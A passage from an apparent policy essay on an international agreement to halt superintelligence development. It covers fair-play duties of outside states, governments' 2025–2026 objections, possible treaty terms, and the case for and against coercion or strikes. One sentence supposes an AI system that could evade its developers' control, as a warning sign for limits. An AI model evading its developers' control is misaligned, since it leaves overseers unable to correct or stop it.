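The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed on September 29, 2026, restrains developers even less. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the single page calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and refers only vaguely to future laws. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules, though Trump called it "morally binding".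 A promise can morally bind the companies that made it, but it gives them no claim on a foreign company that did not. The signatories are also still developing more powerful AI, so a foreign company has very little restraint to benefit from.

If the MIRI agreement were in force, a state that could build superintelligence and kept working on it would not meet the first condition for the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, because its own project would keep the others from producing that benefit. The members would have to complain instead that it was endangering them. The state could meet the condition for the benefit of extra time from the day the leading developers stopped.

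Most states could not build superintelligence even if they tried. The members' restraint would protect these states, as a fence built by others protects a villager, so they could meet the first condition for both goods.

The second condition, that members bear real burdens, would be easy to meet. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI, impose costs on industry and end the American lead. But these burdens would fall mainly on countries with advanced AI companies. A member with no such companies would have sacrificed little, so it would have weak grounds for complaining that an outsider was taking advantage of it.

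The third condition is harder to satisfy, because a halt would also delay things that people want. Suppose an outsider values the extra safety at 8 but loses 6 because new medicines and economic growth arrive more slowly. The halt leaves it better off by 2. If it would lose another 5 by carrying its share of the burden, it would end up 3 worse off than if there were no halt, so it would owe nothing in fairness. A government that considered extinction a serious possibility would value the safety far more and would probably meet the condition.

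The fair share in the fourth condition would differ greatly between states. Only members of the Executive Council would pay for the coalition's regular budget, so a poor outsider would not be avoiding that cost. It might be obliged only to refuse to resell chips or to host laboratories that had moved to escape the rules. A state with a growing AI industry would have much more to give up, and it could object that a freeze would preserve the leaders' advantage.

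A state could sometimes contribute its share without restraining itself. If it were several years behind, it could perhaps fund inspections, or do safety research that helped the members as much as its restraint would. Once it was close to the most advanced systems, neither would be an adequate substitute, because its project could end the delay.

A government that urged the United States and China to stop while subsidizing its own developers would meet the fifth condition, acceptance, because it would be taking the extra time knowingly and willingly. A government that sincerely believed the danger was imaginary would have Lefkowitz's excuse. Many governments would have that excuse, because experts disagree far more about AI than about the climate.

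Armstrong's version of fair play would excuse fewer outsiders, because it makes no exception for sincere ignorance when a state adds to others' costs. MIRI notes that members would have to monitor even outsiders that posed no direct threat. An outsider with many chips would need more monitoring than one with none, so it would add to the cost of the safety it enjoyed, whatever its government believed. The extra cost would come from its chips, not from its enjoyment of the safety, so the members' complaint would be partly about harm.

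Denying chips to outsiders would weaken any fairness claim against them. An outsider that can't buy chips has to forgo advanced AI much as the members do, even though it never agreed to do so. If it loses as much as it would have by doing its fair share, it has no unfair advantage left to remove. The members might still need to deny it chips for their own safety, but they could not justify further sanctions by calling it a free rider.

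The fair-play argument would be least useful to a coalition of middle powers trying to bring in the United States and China. The middle powers would have little advanced AI to give up, so their restraint would barely benefit the superpowers. They could accuse the superpowers of endangering them, but not of free riding on their sacrifices.

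## Objections to binding states to AI restraint, and terms that might meet them

No government has yet had to decide whether to join an agreement like MIRI's, so nobody knows which states would refuse. But many governments took positions on international AI rules in 2025 and 2026, and their objections would probably come up again in any negotiation over restraint. Changing the terms could meet some of these objections, but would usually weaken the agreement.

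### Governments' positions in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where all governments can discuss policy. Neither can bind anyone. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union welcomed the consensus behind the plan, and developing countries stressed sovereignty and the need to include them fully in shaping the rules.

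In February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. Citing sovereignty, it called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. That month, the White House science adviser told governments in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The United States still signed the summit's declaration, as did China, the EU and every other G7 country, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

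President Trump took the same position on November 19, 2026, when he told leaders at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quoted the same sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust". The difference matters because a government that opposes only globalist regulation could still adopt strict rules of its own. In both versions, Trump also acknowledged some danger, saying that leaders must be very careful in managing AI's "bad elements".

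China has been much friendlier to international rules in public. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China is also setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries had signed the founding agreement by the summer of 2026. But Chatham House, a British research institute, judged that China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. If so, China may support international governance but reject the checks that would make a limit on training credible.

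The EU supports both UN bodies. At the Global Dialogue's first session in July 2026, it asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). It had just postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in its own AI Act by 16 months.

In September 2026, Finland and Norway went further, calling for frontier models to be tested before release and for states to explore creating an international institution. Their appeal still fell well short of calling for a halt. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) reported in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that 22 leaders supported it at its launch.

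### Disagreement about the danger

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that "we refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. Kratsios complained that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries. None of the three said how likely he thought a catastrophe was, so it is hard to tell whether they doubted the danger or thought regulation would do more harm.

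An independent assessment of the risk could narrow the disagreement, and the UN panel is an obvious place to start. Its co-chairs have made no policy recommendations, because they think recommendations would politicize the evidence. This might help the panel keep sceptical governments' trust, but an agreement would also need someone to decide whether a particular system was too dangerous to build.

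That person or body would have to work quickly. The panel reports once a year, and its first report found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, capacity grows three- to eightfold between reports. Assessors would probably need to work year-round and test unreleased models, which would expose companies' trade secrets.

Governments would also have to trust the assessors. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee because of his links to Russian state institutions. Britain urged the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

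The main drawback for supporters of restraint is that the assessors might find less danger than supporters fear. A sceptical state would have no reason to take the process seriously if members kept the limits whatever the assessors found. But if members lifted the limits whenever the evidence was inconclusive, they could be without them when they most needed them. The panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

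States could compromise by agreeing now on limits that take effect only if assessors find certain warning signs, such as an AI system that could evade its developers' control. Suppose a sceptical state would lose 20 units of benefit under the limits but sees only a 5% chance that the signs will appear. Its expected loss from signing is 1 unit. A worried state that puts the chance at 60% would expect to get the limits it wants, so both could sign because they disagree about how likely the signs are.

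Such an agreement would be weaker than an immediate halt, because it would protect nobody if the danger came without the agreed signs, and it would let developers get much closer to superintelligence before they had to stop. Its supporters would have to decide whether a sceptical state's participation was worth those risks.

### Preserving the leaders' advantage

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and said France intended to take part in the race, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

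States that trail in AI have reason to worry about a freeze. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, while all other countries share the remaining 10%. A limit on new training would apply equally to everyone, but the leaders would still have better models and far more chips.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar inequality. It let the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many other members complain that the five have not kept that promise.

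Letting other countries train models as good as the leaders' existing ones would remove much of the inequality. But it would weaken restraint, because more developers would learn to build advanced systems and inspectors would have to distinguish permitted training runs from forbidden ones. Sharing access to existing models would narrow the gap with less risk.

States that are behind in AI might also want a vote on the training limits. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, the United States and China could each block a change. If every state had one vote, developing countries could raise the limits until their own companies had caught up. An intermediate rule, modeled on the Montreal Protocol, would require a majority of the states with advanced AI companies and a majority of the rest to approve a change.

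That rule would protect both groups, but it would make the limits hard to tighten. This drawback is serious because, at the rate of progress the MIRI drafters cite, a training run at a fixed limit could in three years match one that uses 27 times as much computing power today. The agreement could let technical staff lower the limit between votes, unless majorities of both groups overruled them. Members would then have to accept some limits they had not voted for, though they would have agreed to the procedure when they joined.

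An expiry date would assure other countries that the leaders' advantage would not be permanent. It might also persuade a sceptic, because it would limit the total loss. A country that lost 2 units a year under a halt would lose 10 units over five years and 60 over thirty. But companies would have a reason to keep their staff and chips ready for when the limits ended, and states might start racing again just before then. If renewal required consensus, any one state could end the agreement by refusing to renew it.

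A review clause is safer than an expiry date because the limits continue unless members vote to change them, but it gives other countries less bargaining power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and when its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, states without nuclear weapons gave up their best opportunity to demand faster disarmament. A reasonable compromise might keep the ban on the most dangerous work in force until members repeal it, but require them to renew the stricter limits on ordinary models every few years.

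### Lost development

Many poor countries worry most about missing out on AI's benefits. Shettima said that AI could transform healthcare, education and agriculture. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned that today's digital divide could become an AI divide and asked for technology transfer and affordable access. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

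Members could offer these countries access to AI systems that assessors considered safe. Suppose a country expects AI to add 20 units to its economy over ten years, and existing systems could provide 15 of them. Under a halt, the country would lose only 5 units if it had full access to those systems, but all 20 if it had no access.

The harm to restraint would depend on the form of access. A country that used a model through a service in a member state could run hospitals and schools with it, and the operator could watch for misuse and withdraw the service. If members gave away the model's weights, they could not take them back, and others could build more dangerous models from them. Chips pose a similar problem, because a country can use the same ones for medical research or for a forbidden training run.

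Members could pay for the remaining loss of 5 units. If the country valued the extra safety at 3, a payment of 2 would leave it no worse off than if there were no halt. Unlike chips, money would not directly help anyone build superintelligence unless a government spent it on AI research. But nobody knows what future AI systems would have been worth, so governments could easily exaggerate their losses, as they could with oil left in the ground. Members might do better to pay for something they can measure, such as clinics, electricity or training for engineers.

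They would also have to raise the money. Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A 1% levy on that spending would raise almost $7 billion a year, but a halt would probably greatly reduce it. The countries with the largest AI industries would be paying others while giving up the most. Ecuador's failed appeal for its rainforest is a discouraging precedent.

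Paying states to join is most promising for countries that would otherwise have mainly bought AI from abroad. It would do little to persuade a state that expected to win the AI race, because that state would expect to gain much more from winning than members could offer.

### Dependence on foreign chips and models

Access can also make a country dependent on whoever provides it. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries risked "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions", including some trained on their own data. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, had accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" through AI.

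Kratsios told developing countries that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic, but that American companies could build AI infrastructure that the countries would own. In November 2026, however, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence for advanced AI chips. Its purpose was to stop China and other rivals from using computing power in those countries. The rule gave the five governments reason to doubt they could rely on American supplies.

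An agreement for AI restraint would give members even more control over chips. A country deciding whether to join might fear that members would use this control in unrelated disputes over trade or territory. Members could promise to keep supplying any state that followed the limits, and to cut off supplies only after an independent body had found a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency set a precedent by keeping a reserve of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan for eligible countries whose normal supply fails.

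For chips, the guarantee could be dangerous because a state might finish a forbidden training run before an independent body had examined the evidence. By the MIRI drafters' figures, a thousand H100 chips could reach the draft's upper training limit in less than two weeks. If the state was only renting the chips remotely, members could suspend its access at once and restore it if the body found no breach.

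Guaranteeing remote access would therefore be safest for members, but it would leave the other country most dependent on them. Members could reduce this problem by placing the chips in several countries, so that no single government controlled the supply. But each additional site would need inspectors, and one careless host could let chips disappear.

### Rules from states that resisted rules

Suppose the United States changed its mind and, with China, founded the coalition that MIRI proposes. Other states could object that the Americans had opposed international controls while their companies built a lead, and were now asking everyone else to stop.

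Several governments have said they want a part in writing the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, called for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for the same opportunity for Africa and linked this to the continent's minerals. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, criticized a handful of technology companies for bypassing the UN and its panel.

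The founders' past conduct would not make another country's project any safer. A factory owner who polluted a river for years can still be right that a new factory upstream would poison it. But their past conduct does affect what the founders can fairly ask of others. They could answer part of the complaint by stopping their own projects and admitting inspectors before pressuring anyone else. They would lose some of their lead if others continued, but they would also give outsiders some evidence that they believed in the danger.

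Opening the drafting to every state would answer more of the complaint, but it could take a long time. The Global Dialogue's first session followed six months of consultations and drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That session produced a summary of the discussion, but a treaty would require states to agree on a text. The founders could start sooner with temporary rules for themselves and promise to revise them at a conference within two years. The wider conference might weaken the limits, but rules that more states had helped write would probably be easier to defend to holdouts.

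### Can members regulate states outside?

A critic of the MIRI draft doubted that the coalition would ever be strong enough to pressure anyone. If China proposed the agreement, American leaders could accuse it of trying to slow them down. Even an American president who shared the concern would have to persuade political allies and business leaders to give up power, perhaps permanently. States that did not fear superintelligence might see the agreement as a power grab that violated the international order.

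One of the drafters replied that the agreement assumes at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. Those leaders would be working to keep AI infrastructure from outsiders. A state could join and get chips to run existing models, or stay out and either go without chips or risk members disrupting its AI projects, so refusing to sign would not be very attractive.

That is a good reply for states that depend on imported chips. Chatham House found that many developing countries put access to AI infrastructure ahead of writing their own regulations, and that middle powers are less willing to adopt strict rules because they worry about access. An offer of access should appeal to them. But the reply works only if the countries that control the supply have already joined, and it leaves open why they would join.

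It also works against a coalition of middle powers, because the United States can offer access too. In June 2026, the Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. The Netherlands could still withhold ASML's chip-printing machines, but it would now be breaking with a partner as well as losing sales.

Chatham House thought that lasting AI governance might emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing had become clearly more politically damaging than cooperating. If so, states could usefully prepare an agreement in advance, but they could not count on having the chance to use it, because some of the accidents they fear would leave nobody alive to negotiate.

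### A capable state that sincerely denies the danger

The terms discussed so far might satisfy a state that wants more money, access or influence, but they would do much less to persuade one that can build superintelligence and believes it is safe. Such a state would see a halt as giving up an enormous benefit to prevent an imaginary danger.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that no state would race if it understood the threat, because its leaders don't want to die either. It compares such leaders with North Korea's, who built nuclear weapons but have not used them. The comparison doesn't help with leaders who sincerely deny the threat, because they don't fear superintelligence and so aren't deterred by it.

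The supplement therefore also proposes that an alliance of worried powers make clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Even a leader who disagreed about the danger might not want to challenge them. If this warning failed to deter a state, members might have to use force, which the supplement accepts could lead to war if that state escalated. It argues that saving the human race would justify the risk.

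The case for some coercion is strong. People in other countries would bear most of the danger without having agreed to it, and the responsible government's good faith would not make a disaster any less deadly for them. The objective test in the International Court of Justice's climate opinion would not excuse a government for sincerely doubting that the risk was real. If the agreement's members are right about the danger and fail to act, they will not be able to correct the mistake later.

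But the members may be wrong about how dangerous the state's AI project is. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a war 200. Attacking the state's AI facilities has a 50% chance of preventing the project and a 20% chance of starting a war, so the expected harm from war is 40. If the project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the attack prevents an expected harm of 50 and is narrowly worthwhile. If the chance is 1%, it prevents an expected harm of only 5, which is less than the expected harm from war.

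Attacking and not attacking come out even when the estimated risk is 8%. The divided panel in the earlier example gave an average of almost 7%, so members who relied on that figure should not attack, while members who trusted the minority's 20% should. Whether members should go to war would therefore depend on the same disagreement about the danger that kept the state out of the agreement.

A supporter of force could say that human extinction would be far more than five times as bad as a war. If we counted its harm as 10,000 units, the attack would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.8%. But if we count the harm of a catastrophe as large enough, almost any fear would justify a war, including fears like those about the Large Hadron Collider. Before acting, members should have good evidence that the danger is probable as well as grave, and they should have stronger evidence to bomb a country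 than to refuse to sell it chips.

Members of an AI coalition have reason to be cautious about their own judgment. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Coalition members would also have an interest in believing the worst about a rival, because stopping it would protect their own lead. A government that thought its project harmless would have every reason to see an attack as aggression, so it might retaliate harder than one that knew its project was risky.

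Like the MIRI drafters, the supplement cites the 2025 American strike on Iran as a precedent, but later events make it less reassuring. The United States and Israel bombed Iran again in February 2026, starting an energy crisis. That November, the International Energy Agency still called it the largest threat to energy security in history, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but a state capable of building superintelligence might well have them. If war with such a state meant a loss of 500 units instead of 200, the break-even probability in the example would rise from 8% to 20%.

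Milder pressure carries less risk if the members turn out to be wrong. They could deny the state chips, withhold their own research, and explain publicly what evidence would lead them to end the pressure. A sincere government should also be more open to evidence than one that is bluffing. Members could propose joint tests and ask the government to name in advance the results that would change its mind. If it refused to name any or to let anyone inspect the project, members would have a better case for tougher sanctions.

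These measures take time, and members may have little of it if the state already has the chips it needs. Force would be easiest to justify if inspectors or intelligence services had strong evidence that a dangerous system was close to completion, and if an attack could stop it without starting a larger war. Members could rarely be sure of either. If the state outside the agreement were the United States, as its government's statements in 2026 suggest it might be, an attack would be reckless by almost any estimate, and the other countries would have to rely on persuasion and on whatever supplies they were willing to withhold.
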